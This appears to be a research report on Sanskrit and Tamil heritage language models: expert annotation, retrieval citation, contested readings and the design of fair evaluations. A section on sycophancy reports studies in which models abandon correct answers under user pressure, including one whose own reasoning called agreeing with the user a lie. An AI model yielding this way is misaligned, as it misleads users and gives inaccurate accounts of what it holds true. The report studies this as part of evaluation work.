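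The evidence for the partnership itself is better. In *The Return of Sanskrit*, a feature in the New Indian Express's Sunday magazine, Rao (2026) reports that IIT Madras was working with Madras Sanskrit College on a Sanskrit language model. Rao also describes the work of Deepak Paramashivan, who teaches Sanskrit and Indian logic at IIT Madras. One of the two experts at Acharya-AI's first session was a Deepak Paramasivam, probably the same person under another spelling. So the blog posts are almost certainly about this college, and the IIT Madras model probably grew out of Acharya-AI or at least shares people with it.

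How Articul8 became involved is less clear. The college's pages on Acharya-AI don't mention the company, and the earliest public link between them is the September launch, which the college organised, according to News Today. Articul8 may have joined the IIT Madras project as its commercial partner, or the college may be helping with two separate models. The same corrected texts could be used for both models, so there is no strong reason to prefer either explanation. Either way, the college probably contributed mainly texts and scholars to the platform, since Articul8 already had software for tracing answers to documents.

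### The work that experts can do

The table sets out the main tasks. As before, "not found" means only that no statement turned up.

| Task | What the expert decides | Reported for Laya or the Chennai platform |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing editions | Which version of a work the model learns and quotes | Not found; Acharya-AI "curates" texts, without further detail |
| Correcting scanned text | What the page really says | Acharya-AI digitises texts; who corrects them not found |
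| Marking word boundaries and grammar | How a line divides and what each word does in it | Not found |
| Writing and ranking answers | What a good explanation looks like | Not found |
| Recording recitation | How a text should sound | Not found |
| Examining the finished model | Whether its answers are correct | Not found |

Articul8's only statement on the subject that turned up is the general one in Hindustan Times, which doesn't mention any of these tasks.

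**The choice of edition** can change a model's answer. Many printed versions of the Mahābhārata include a popular story in which the god Gaṇeśa writes down the epic as its author dictates. The editors of the critical edition, who compared manuscripts from all over India, left the story out of the main text. A model that retrieves only from that text couldn't cite the story, and might answer a student that it isn't in the Mahābhārata. A scholar would know to keep both versions and label them.

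**Correcting scanned text** takes far longer than producing it. According to Thanjavur Parampara, in-house software converted more than 1,000 Sanskrit books into editable text in less than 24 hours. Suppose each book has 200 pages of 1,500 characters, and the software gets 99 percent of the characters right. The number of errors is then

1,000 × 200 × 1,500 × 0.01 = 3 million

At ten seconds per correction, one person would need more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, not counting the time spent finding the errors. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the speed of conversion is a poor measure of how much reliable text a project has.

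Manuscripts are even harder for software to read. It usually finds the lines on a page and then reads them one at a time, but where a scribe wrote the lines close together, vowel signs from one line run into the next. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University-Led Research Achieves AI Breakthrough in Transcribing Sanskrit Manuscripts* reports major progress on handwritten Sanskrit. A parliamentary committee put the number of manuscripts in India, in all languages, at 22.5 million, and the government's Gyan Bharatam Mission aims to digitise 10 million of them by 2031. The Week's *India's manuscript mission needs a faster pace, says parliamentary panel* (2026) reports a considerable gap between putting scans online and making them usable as text. The committee wants the public to help with transcription. Volunteers who know the script could do much of this work, leaving the damaged and doubtful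 passages to scholars.

Very few people can check texts in the language of the Kwakwa̱ka̱ʼwakw, an Indigenous people of British Columbia. Researchers in Canada want to make these texts readable by computer, but The Logic reports that much of the transcription and proofreading had fallen to elders, the most fluent speakers, whose remaining time is limited. Sanskrit has many more trained readers, but few of them may be able to confidently correct a difficult work of logic or ritual.

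**Marking word boundaries and grammar** has the best evidence of a benefit. ByT5-Sanskrit splits lines into words well even though scholars had checked less than 1 percent of its training text, so a small amount of expert annotation can evidently help a lot when it matches the task. No published cost per word was found, so the benefit per hour of a scholar's work is unknown.

Developers can make that hour go further by sending experts only the doubtful cases, as the digital edition of Śaṅkara's commentaries does. This misses mistakes that the software makes confidently, so the scholar should also check a random sample. If 1 percent of the words were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 random words would be

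0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A sample of that size with no errors is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. Checking the sample takes a scholar perhaps a day or two, much less time than checking everything.

Scholars can teach a model how to explain by **writing and ranking answers**. A scholar might write an answer that quotes a verse, divides it into words, gives a plain translation and names the commentator it follows. Fine-tuning on enough of these makes the model likely to do the same. Ranking is quicker, because the scholar only chooses the better of two answers, but it gives the model less information. If a scholar rejects an answer for one wrong case ending, the ranking shows only that the other answer was better.

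**Recording recitation** helps with speech. LDC-IL, an Indian repository of language data, describes a Sanskrit collection made with help from IIT Bombay that has about 78 hours of speech and 45,953 sentences. It includes readings from scholarly treatises, stories, radio programmes and unscripted talk. Vagdhenu, a tool by Prathosh AP of the Indian Institute of Science, chants any Sanskrit verse it is given. Open's *The Second Life of Sanskrit* reports that Prathosh used it on about 18,000 verses of the Bhāgavatam, a long devotional work. But a model that speaks well doesn't necessarily understand any better. The two readings of *śveto dhāvati* sound alike, so a recording of the line can't show which one is meant.

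Outsiders would learn the most from having scholars examine the finished model. Preferably, the examiners should not have written the training answers, because people tend to approve of explanations that resemble their own. They should also ask narrow questions. ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, found in its work on museum and library collections that AI does best when people break a research question into smaller tasks and guide it with expert knowledge and targeted tests. For a verse, an examiner could mark the word division, grammar, translation and reference separately, so that readers can see which of them went wrong.

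### How an answer leads back to a passage

The source tracing that Arul describes for the Chennai platform probably relies on retrieval. Rao reports that students at IIT Madras have already built a retrieval system that explains classical texts from traditional commentaries. Suppose a student asks such a system whether Śaṅkara thought that liberation requires ritual:

1. Beforehand, the developer cuts the collection into short passages and labels each with its work, chapter, verse and edition.
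2. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The program does the same with the student's question and compares the two lists, *a* and *b*. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.
4. The system adds the highest-scoring passages, with their labels, to the model's input.
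5. The model writes an answer and puts a label after each claim. The system turns the labels into links.

The label shows that the passage exists and that the model connected it with the claim, but not that the passage supports the claim.

Sanskrit commentaries are especially risky here because their authors usually state an opponent's view before refuting it, often without naming the opponent. In his commentary on the Gītā, Śaṅkara reports the view that liberation comes from knowledge combined with ritual, and then answers *tad asat*, "that is wrong". If the software cut the text just before those two words, the student could get an answer that Śaṅkara thought ritual necessary, the opposite of what he believed, supported by a genuine passage from his commentary.

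The model can also take an explanation from a commentator such as Śaṅkara but cite the verse he was explaining. The student will then think the verse itself contains the explanation. Or the model may write the answer from what it learned in training, then cite whichever passage looks closest.

A simple program can catch invented quotations by comparing every quoted word with the stored text. Catching the other failures requires understanding the passage. Developers can ask a second model whether the passage supports the claim, but if that model also misunderstands philosophical Sanskrit, it may repeat the first one's mistake. Longer passages help, and so do labels that mark where an opponent is speaking. Scholars would have to add many of these labels, which may be one of the best uses of their time. ThePrint's *India is racing to decode its ancient manuscripts & medical texts* similarly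 concludes that AI helps to extract the text of manuscripts, but that interpretation remains a deeply human challenge.

### "You are that" or "you are not that"

Even a perfect citation can't settle some questions. In Chāndogya Upaniṣad 6.8.7, the sage Uddālaka tells his son Śvetaketu about the subtle source of everything and ends with *sa ātmā tat tvam asi*, which most commentators take to mean "that is the self; you are that". Madhva, a 13th-century philosopher who held that God and individual souls are forever distinct, took the end of the line to mean "you are not that". Both readings follow the rules of sandhi:

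- "You are that" is *ātmā tat tvam asi*. Nothing changes where *ātmā* meets *tat*.
- "You are not that" starts as *ātmā atat tvam asi*, where the prefix *a-* means "not". Pāṇini's rule 6.1.101 merges *ā* and *a* into a single *ā*, which gives *ātmātat tvam asi*.

The two readings sound the same, and scribes generally wrote without spaces between words. An editor who prints a space before *tat* has therefore decided against Madhva, and so has a scholar who chooses that edition for a model without adding a note. Retrieval can cause a similar problem. People usually quote only the three words *tat tvam asi*. A passage that starts there omits the preceding word, which contains the vowel that makes Madhva's reading possible, and a model given only that passage could reasonably call his reading a mistake.

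The context offers support for both readings. Śaṅkara's, "you are that", follows naturally from what Uddālaka has just said, that everything has this subtle source as its self. Uddālaka also begins his teaching with clay, which is the one reality in everything people make from it. And an author who wanted to deny something would more often use the separate word *na*, "not". Madhva's followers point out that Śvetaketu came home from his studies conceited, and that his father would be unlikely to cure him by telling him he was God. They also appeal to the comparisons that accompany the line, which occurs nine times in the chapter. In one of them, rivers flow into the sea and no longer know which river they were. Śaṅkara's followers see separate things becoming one, but Madhva's reply that the water of each river is still there, even if nobody can tell it apart.

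Most readers outside Madhva's school find his division of the words strained, but a scholar who marked the word boundaries perfectly would still have to choose among three interpretations of the line. Śaṅkara, in the eighth century, took it to mean that the innermost self is identical with Brahman, the ultimate reality. Rāmānuja, some three centuries later, divided the words in the same way but held that souls are real and form the body of God. For him, "you" refers through Śvetaketu's soul to the God who dwells within it. The American Sanskritist Joel Brereton argued in 1986 that *tat* doesn't refer to Brahman but means something like "in that way", so the line describes how Śvetaketu exists.

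### One answer or several?

A developer could have the model give the reading that most commentators support. This suits beginners, who may only want to know what a famous line means, without a survey of medieval philosophy. It also avoids false balance, since giving Madhva's split the same space as the usual one could make a reader think that Sanskritists are evenly divided. A teacher in one tradition may reasonably want a model that explains that tradition consistently.

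The model could instead report what each school says. Scholars could then check its answer on *tat tvam asi* without agreeing on theology. A follower of Śaṅkara and a follower of Madhva disagree on whether the soul is God, but both can confirm that Madhva read *atat*. The model can also cite each commentator for his own view, so the links lead to passages that support the claims.

This approach would also help with Subramaniyan's complaint about chatbots that agree too easily. The model should distinguish disputed readings from mistakes, because answering "scholars differ" to both would be as unhelpful as agreeing with everything. If a user proposes "you are not that", the model should answer that this is Madhva's reading and explain why most others reject it, rather than simply agree or call it an error. If the user claims that *asi* means "he is", the model should correct them, because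 *asi* is the second person, "you are", and all the schools agree on this.

Reporting the different schools' readings is therefore the better default for disputed lines. The answer can be short, for example that most commentators read "you are that" but disagree about what it means, while Madhva reads "you are not that". The student can then ask for more. One answer is enough for ordinary grammar and undisputed lines.

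It takes some work to build a system that does this reliably, because both retrieval and training tend to favour the majority. Suppose ten passages in a collection are equally relevant to a question and eight come from Śaṅkara's school. If the system in effect picks three at random, the chance that all three come from that school is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 0.47

The model would receive no other view nearly half the time. The developer can avoid this by searching each school's commentaries separately and taking the best passage from each.

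Ranking causes a less obvious problem. Developers often train a scoring program on experts' choices, so that the probability of an expert preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If seven scholars in ten prefer Śaṅkara's reading, it scores about 0.85 higher than Madhva's. A model trained only to get the highest score will give Śaṅkara's reading every time, so the three scholars who disagreed have no effect on the answer. The developer could instead ask the scholars to rank answers by how accurately they report each school, which people from different schools can more easily agree on.

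So it matters who sits on the panel. The college teaches several traditions, which helps, but no public account explains how it or Articul8 handles disagreements among them. The college also has views of its own. According to Dinamalar, plans for a new centre there include a "True Itihasa Project" to "authentically rewrite India's historical narrative" (*itihāsa* is traditional history, including the epics). Historians would dispute parts of any such account, and if only its supporters examined a model, the model could present it as settled fact. Sol's developers face the same question in Tamil, where readers still disagree about whether *Neṭunalvāṭai* is a love poem.

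Articul8 could deal with much of this by recording, for each correction, the old reading, the new one, the scholar who made the change and the reason. A misprint needs only the correct spelling and the page it came from. If the reason is "Śaṅkara says so", the correction should change the model's account of Śaṅkara but not of Madhva.

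## Are the models better than ChatGPT, Claude and other general-purpose models?

No test results for Laya or Sol have been found, so there is no public evidence that either model is better. The only comparison traced to Articul8 is Subramaniyan's account of general-purpose models agreeing with a wrong interpretation. It is believable because current models often give in to persistent users in English too, but it covers only half of what a fair test would measure. In published comparisons on Sanskrit, a small specialised model was clearly better at putting verse into prose order, while general-purpose models were better at translation once they were given similar examples. Those general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

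### The wrong interpretation

According to a photo caption in Hindustan Times, Subramaniyan says that ChatGPT, Claude and other general-purpose models "eventually accepted and agreed with the incorrect ..." when someone presented it to them. None of the sources found identifies the text being interpreted, the model versions, the number of attempts or Laya's own answer.

The text matters because, as with the disputed lines discussed earlier, a reading that looks wrong may have respectable defenders.

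The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary. Suppose a model accepts a particular wrong reading in one conversation out of ten. Someone who tries ten separate conversations will see it give in at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and could then truthfully report that the model agreed. The word "eventually" suggests that the models resisted at first, but it could refer to a second message or a twentieth.

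The caption's claim also covers only the general-purpose models. Laya may have rejected the interpretation, or Articul8 may not have tried it on Laya. If the company's scholars had used the same passage in training, a correct answer from Laya would show that it had learned that passage, which is much less useful than resisting bad suggestions about passages it wasn't trained on.

### How easily current models give in

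Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Researchers often measure it by asking a model a question, objecting to its answer, and checking whether the answer changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the change regressive sycophancy if the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It calls the change progressive sycophancy if the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, which a user would normally call a correction.

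Short sycophancy tests have become too easy for recent models. The best-known ones from 2025 were fairly brief. SycEval used scripted chains of objections, and SYCON-Bench used five-turn conversations. In June 2026, *Narration-of-Thought* reported results from three short probes on four models, covering opinions, objections and false premises, and the sycophancy rate was zero in 22 of the 24 combinations tested.

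Results are very different in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user who firmly believed something false and made a new argument at every turn. The test had 100 questions, each containing a false assumption. In one conversation, the user thought traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but by the twelfth turn it had agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, which is separate from the reply, it had described agreeing with the user as a lie.

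| Model | Wrong in the first answer | Wrong within 5 turns | Wrong within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The later columns include answers that were wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, so its own figures may be slightly flattering, although a human who checked 100 turns agreed with its verdicts 88 percent of the time. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, though a company trying to show a rival's weakness might.

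*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used gentler conversations with only five messages from the user. The eight widely used models it tested still tended to yield to the user. When told to put accuracy first, they overcorrected and became cold and dismissive. The scenarios were probably harder than everyday conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each and preferred one that another model had already failed.

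How a user objects matters as much as how long they keep objecting. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models moral questions, then replayed each conversation with and without one extra line from the user, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the line stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when it mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed more by the mild challenge, with an increase of 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opinion. The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated.

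"Claude" is too vague a name for a test report, because Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points under the confident opinion while Claude Opus 5 did not move.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic audited its own models for unprompted praise, agreement and apology, and scored Opus 5.5 at 1.60 and Opus 5 at 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A model could do well on this audit and still abandon a correct reading of a verse under pressure.

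Sanskrit should make the problem worse. When Huang and Zhang asked models moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where a model's own answers varied than where it always gave the same answer. A model's answers are more likely to vary on an obscure verse than on traffic lights. Subramaniyan's observation is therefore quite plausible, but much of what he demonstrated in Sanskrit may be a general weakness of chatbots, and Laya could easily share it. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, no training method has yet been established as a fix. If Articul8 built Laya on an open-weight model, Laya started with that model's tendencies.

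### A fair test needs sound readings too

A model that rejects every reading a user suggests would get a perfect score on a test containing only wrong readings. The test therefore also has to include unusual but valid readings, which the model should accept as possible.

The following example is invented. Examiners put 100 wrong readings and 100 sound but unusual ones to two models:

| | Wrong readings rejected | Sound readings rejected | Correct decisions out of 200 |
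|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 40 | 95 + 60 = 155 (77.5%) |
| Model B | 80 | 5 | 80 + 95 = 175 (87.5%) |

Model A looks better in a demonstration that uses only wrong readings, but Model B makes the right decision more often overall because A also rejects 40 correct readings.

The result depends partly on how often users are wrong. If a share *w* of their suggestions is wrong, the two models decide correctly at these rates:

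A: 0.95*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*)

B: 0.80*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*)

The rates are equal at *w* = 0.7, so Model A is the better choice only if more than 70 percent of suggestions are wrong, which might be true for beginners but probably isn't for Sanskritists. A school might still prefer A if it thinks teaching a student a false reading does more harm than rejecting a true one. Articul8 would have to say who Laya is for before anyone could choose between two such models.

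A test should also show whether a model that accepts a wrong case ending gave in to the user despite having the right answer, or failed to detect the error. Tang and colleagues examined this in models with readable reasoning, and found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed turns in which a model gave in. Their questions were about familiar facts in English, so lack of knowledge may explain more of the mistakes in Sanskrit grammar.

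Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give some reason to expect this. They asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical, with no user pressing for either answer. The models tended to accept ungrammatical sentences rather than object to good ones. The researchers scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement:

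MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors the model catches, FN the number it misses, TN the number of good sentences it accepts and FP the number it rejects. The best model scored 0.36, partly because linguists deliberately chose sentences that current models found hard. The same measure suits the invented example, where model A would score 0.59 and model B 0.76.

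The simplest way to tell sycophancy from weak Sanskrit is to ask the model about each passage twice in separate conversations, once with no suggestion and once with the wrong reading suggested. If the model parses the passage correctly without the suggestion and gives the wrong reading only after it, the problem is sycophancy. If it is wrong both times, the problem is its Sanskrit.

Examiners would also have to give Laya and its rivals the same objections, in the same words and for the same number of turns, and repeat each conversation several times. The objections should include both a firm opinion and a mild "are you sure?", since a model that keeps its answer after one may change it after the other.

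### Turning verse into prose

Das and colleagues' verse-to-prose study from late 2025 is the clearest published example of a specialised model beating general-purpose ones in Sanskrit. The researchers had 22,860 verses with matching prose and kept 2,746 of them for testing.

They scored most systems with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short word sequences an answer shares with the expected one. The prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini included rules, examples and step-by-step reasoning, while the other models were fine-tuned.

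| Model | Mahābhārata | Rāmāyaṇa |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5-Sanskrit, fine-tuned | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4, fine-tuned with rules | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with rules | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.1 | Not reported |

ByT5-Sanskrit, the specialised model, has a large lead over GPT-4o, but the lead shrinks or disappears when the model is tested on a different text from the one it was trained on. After training only on the Mahābhārata, it scored 20.3 on the Rāmāyaṇa, slightly below GPT-4o's 21.2. After training on the Rāmāyaṇa, it scored 27.4 on the Mahābhārata, slightly above GPT-4o's 24.9. Both epics are long narrative poems in similar Sanskrit, so its performance might drop further on court poetry or a verse treatise on medicine. A heritage platform would have to handle all of these.

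BLEU is also a rough measure here. Sanskrit word order is free enough that a good prose version can differ from the expected one. Das and colleagues therefore used a second score, Kendall's tau, which looks only at order:

τ = (pairs of words in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the expected prose is *rāmo vanaṃ gacchati* and a model writes *rāmo gacchati vanaṃ*, two of the three word pairs are in the right order and one isn't, so the word-order score τ is 1/3. ByT5-Sanskrit had a higher τ than the fine-tuned Phi-4 on both the Mahābhārata (0.70 to 0.65) and the Rāmāyaṇa (0.76 to 0.70). The comparison with GPT-4o uses only BLEU.

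In a small human check, one Sanskrit poet, a co-author of the study, gave 50 of ByT5-Sanskrit's answers an average rating of nearly 8 out of 10. He didn't rate the general-purpose models' answers, so his ratings show that ByT5-Sanskrit wrote decent prose but not how far ahead of the other models it was. The study gives 0.818 as evidence that tau agrees with his judgement, but 0.818 is also the average tau in its table of results, so it may not measure agreement.

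GPT-4o improved most when it was given examples. With only a description of the task, it scored 15.2 on the Mahābhārata. Three example pairs of verse and prose raised this to 23.8, and adding the grammatical rules raised it to 24.8. Phi-4 gained more from rules. A prompt with five of them nearly doubled its score, from 10.0 to 19.6. But leaving out any one rule raised the score very slightly, so the exact rules may have mattered less than having detailed instructions.

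One of GPT-4o's mistakes would be hard for a grammar checker to catch. A verse about time ends with the verb *śamayate*, "quells", which GPT-4o changed to *śamayati*. The new form takes its ending from a different set but is also a real word, so the error would show up in a word-by-word comparison with the verse but not in a check against a table of valid forms.

### Translating into English

General-purpose models do better at translation. Nehrdich, Allport and colleagues (2026) collected 391,548 pairs of Sanskrit passages and English translations in *Mitrasamgraha*, ranging from Vedic hymns to late medieval philosophy. They tested commercial models, then fine-tuned smaller open ones on these pairs and on some others that they couldn't publish for licensing reasons. They also tried retrieving similar Sanskrit passages and adding them to the prompt with their translations.

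The table gives two of their scores. ChrF is the character-matching score used earlier for Tamil, and GEMBA is a rating by another language model.

| Model | chrF | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 38.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with retrieved examples | 38.8 | 88.6 |
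| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieved examples | 38.8 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning brought a weak translator roughly level with GPT-4o on GEMBA, which is impressive for a model with 9 billion parameters. Claude and Gemini still scored higher on GEMBA without retrieved examples, and with them they scored higher on both metrics.

Neither score is very reliable for comparing models this close together. The GEMBA ratings came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rated its own translations highest among the unaided models. Any bias towards its own translations can't explain the whole result, because it rated Claude's above its own once both models had examples. GEMBA also matched expert Sanskritists' judgement better than chrF did.

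A model scores higher on chrF when it uses the same words as one particular translator. Nehrdich and colleagues compared seven good English translations of 100 Bhagavad Gītā verses with one another, and the average chrF was only 44.0. Some of the fine-tuned model's gain in chrF may therefore come from learning older translators' vocabulary rather than from understanding more Sanskrit.

They also tested something close to Articul8's main idea. Adding a grammatical analysis of each passage to the prompt raised the GEMBA score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, from 79.6 to 81.1. Adding a few retrieved passages with human translations instead raised it to 84.7. Adding the analysis to these translations left GEMBA at 84.7 but lowered chrF from 37.1 to 34.6. For this model, then, the translations helped more than the grammar. A stronger model might use the analysis better, and an error in the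 analysis could have misled this one.

*MITRA* (2026) specialised Gemma 2 by training it on Sanskrit, Pāli, Tibetan and Buddhist Chinese together. Its translation tests include only other open models, so they don't show how it compares with Claude or Gemini.

### How much the newest models change the picture

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025. GPT-5 mini is newer, but it is a small, cheap model, so its low score in the verse test is a poor guide to how larger GPT-5 models would do. All these results are dated. They show which methods helped at the time, but not whether Laya would beat the general-purpose models people use now.

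Searches turned up no Sanskrit comparison that includes one of the strongest 2026 models, though one may exist, so the available evidence is indirect. Vasuki's *AI for proofreading* (June 2025) found Claude 4 "somewhat useful" for spotting errors in Sanskrit text, with some false alarms. A year later, Maharaj relied on Claude Opus for much of the digital edition described earlier, but warned of such models' "confident error". This suggests progress since Dezső and others complained on INDOLOGY about chatbots, but the tasks are too different to measure it.

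Evidence from other Indian languages is more direct. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,471 questions about India, translated into 19 Indian languages. The leading commercial model scored highest by a wide margin. Among open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B, an Indian model of almost the same size that specialises in these languages, in every Indian language tested. The questions tested factual knowledge, though, so the results don't show whether a model can parse a compound word.

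### The case for specialised models

The best argument for specialised models is that general-purpose models learn a language in proportion to how much of it is in their training data. Across the languages that Burkert and colleagues tested, translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of text on the web. Sanskrit's share is small, and only a fraction of it is the classical literature that a heritage model is for. A developer can therefore improve a model at a task by gathering a few thousand expert examples, which is far easier than waiting for more Sanskrit to appear on the web. With 3,667 training pairs, ByT5-Sanskrit beat GPT-4o by almost 14 points on the Mahābhārata.

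Including word-ordering rules in the instructions may add to this advantage. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 on the Mahābhārata, it scored 33.1 with the rules and 11.2 without them. The gap is suspiciously large, because thousands of training examples without the rules barely improved the model, so something else may have gone wrong in that version. But even a much smaller benefit would be useful.

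A model that works out its answer step by step might also be less likely to abandon it when a user objects. In an arithmetic experiment by Huang and Zhang, objections increased how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned a correct answer by 17 to 32 percentage points when the conversation contained only the result and the conclusion, but by 4 to 6 points when it contained the full calculation. Showing how each word splits and which ending it has might similarly help a Sanskrit model keep a correct answer. However, the protection was less certain on a new set of problems, and an incorrect calculation also protected the wrong answer against some objections. An incorrect split could likewise make a Sanskrit model harder to correct.

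### The case for general-purpose models

Supporters of general-purpose models can reply that these models can be given most of a specialised model's knowledge when they need it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no special training on the Mitrasamgraha collection, yet with a few retrieved passages it translated better than a model trained on the whole collection. Its developer can also replace it with a better model every few months, and the passages will still work, whereas a specialised model stays the same until its owner pays to train it again.

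The gap that gives specialised models their advantage is also closing. Burkert and colleagues found that models still translate less common languages worse, but that the difference has been shrinking with successive releases. Questions about Sanskrit also require broad knowledge. A student who asks why Kālidāsa compares a cloud to an elephant needs someone who can parse the verse and who knows about the monsoon, courtly poetry and the student's own language. A program trained to put epic verses in prose order can't help with most of that.

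For questions like this student's, the case for general-purpose models is stronger, provided the model can consult good texts. Specialised programs will probably keep their place in narrow jobs such as splitting lines, which have right answers and let the programs process millions of words cheaply. The two also work well together, as in Maharaj's edition. Laya may be a general-purpose model with Sanskrit texts and tools attached. If so, it is the same kind of system as its rivals, and the main question is how much Articul8's additions help.

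### Results that would decide it

Articul8 could answer that question by testing four systems on the same passages:

| System | What it has |
|---|---|
| 1 | One of the strongest current general-purpose models, alone |
| 2 | The same model with Laya's collection of texts and any grammar program Laya uses |
| 3 | Laya's base model with the same texts and program |
| 4 | Laya |

If Laya beats the first system but not the second, its advantage lies in the texts and tools. These would still be valuable, especially if scholars have corrected them, but a user could get the same benefit by connecting them to another company's model. If Laya also beats the second system, Articul8's training has made it better than a leading general-purpose model with the same texts and tools. Comparing Laya with the third system would show whether that training improved the base model at all. If Articul8 trained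 Laya from scratch, there would be no third system.

The passages should come from works that Articul8 didn't use in training, since ByT5-Sanskrit's drop between the epics shows how much familiar material can raise a model's score. They should include questions about word division, translation and references, and both correct and incorrect suggestions from users. The examiners would then repeat the test with each major new release to find out whether general-purpose models are overtaking Laya. If Laya kept a lead through several releases, that would be strong evidence for specialisation, while losing it within a year would support the case for general-purpose models.

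The questions have to stay secret for this to work, or they will end up in training data. Burkert and colleagues keep theirs private and publish only sample questions and scores. The examiners should also be independent, which is uncommon for Indian models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers report most of the results themselves, on different tests, with no shared standard for Indian languages. One test it describes, IndicParam, has a section that mixes Sanskrit and English, but some of its authors are affiliated with BharatGen, which makes one of the models it covers.

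Sol would need the same four-way comparison on Sangam poems and on colloquial questions typed in Roman letters, because existing Tamil tests barely measure performance on either.

The closer the two systems' scores are, the more questions the examiners need to tell them apart. With 200 questions each, a gap like the one between the invented models A and B, 77.5 against 87.5 percent, would be unlikely to arise by chance. If Laya scored 87 percent and the second system 82, the examiners would need about 400 questions to be reasonably confident that the difference was real. A handful of striking examples on a stage in Chennai would be too few to show whether there was a difference.

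## Who owns the models, who can use them, and what else is being built?

Articul8 planned for a new Indian company to own its heritage models and license the core technology from the American parent. We found no confirmation that the company has raised its money, and no sign that the public can use either model. Other Indian developers have released models that anyone can download, but few focus on classical texts. Exclusive rights could help Articul8 pay for years of scholarly work, but could also keep other scholars from checking and reusing it. A sensible compromise would be to sell the service but release the corrected texts after a few years.

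### The June plan

The Economic Times reported in June 2026 that Articul8 was in talks with investors and hoped to raise $30 million to $50 million for the Indian company. The intellectual property would stay in India, and the company would have an exclusive partnership with Madras Sanskrit College. It would reach customers through consumer businesses, whereas Articul8 mostly sells to banks and industrial firms. A publisher or a learning app, for example, might pay to build Laya into its own product, perhaps without showing customers Laya's name.

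Even $30 million is a lot for a specialised language model. Kumaresan and colleagues spent less than $15,000 on computing and paid services for their two Tamil models. Paying scholars could cost far more. On the assumptions used earlier, correcting 1,000 scanned books would cost about $83,000 at $10 an hour. If the 110,000 texts and manuscripts that Thanjavur Parampara mentions exist and are as long as those books, correcting them would cost about $9 million. Finding the errors and marking the grammar would cost extra.

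In January, the parent company, Articul8 (2026), announced the first part of a funding round that valued it at more than $500 million. Adara Ventures led the round, and the other investors included NXC Corporation and Aditya Birla Ventures, which belongs to a large Indian conglomerate. Articul8 could perhaps have paid for a small Sanskrit project from these funds, but a separate company lets investors back heritage models without also investing in industrial software. If the models don't sell, more of the loss falls on people who chose to fund them.

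### What has happened since

Public sources clearly document only one step in the plan, the platform launch in September. The sources found do not name the Indian company, report any investment in it, or identify a consumer business that sells its models.

A search found no public sign-up page for the Sanskrit platform and no downloadable version of Laya or Sol. Arul describes what users can do on the platform but not who they are. They could be the college's own students and teachers, invited scholars, or anyone who asks. Starting with the college would be sensible, because its teachers could catch mistakes before the public saw them. No platform has launched for Sol.

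### Which parts belong to whom

"Intellectual property kept in India" could cover several things, because a system like Laya has many parts and different owners could control them. The table shows the most likely arrangement under the June plan.

| Part | Who probably controls it |
|---|---|
| Ancient texts | Nobody, since they are long out of copyright |
| Modern editions and translations | Their authors or publishers |
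| Texts that the college's scholars correct or annotate | The college or the Indian company, depending on their contract |
| Open-weight base model, if Laya or Sol has one | Its original developer, which sets the licence |
| Software for training and retrieval | Articul8, which would license it to the Indian company |
| Parameters of the finished models | The Indian company |

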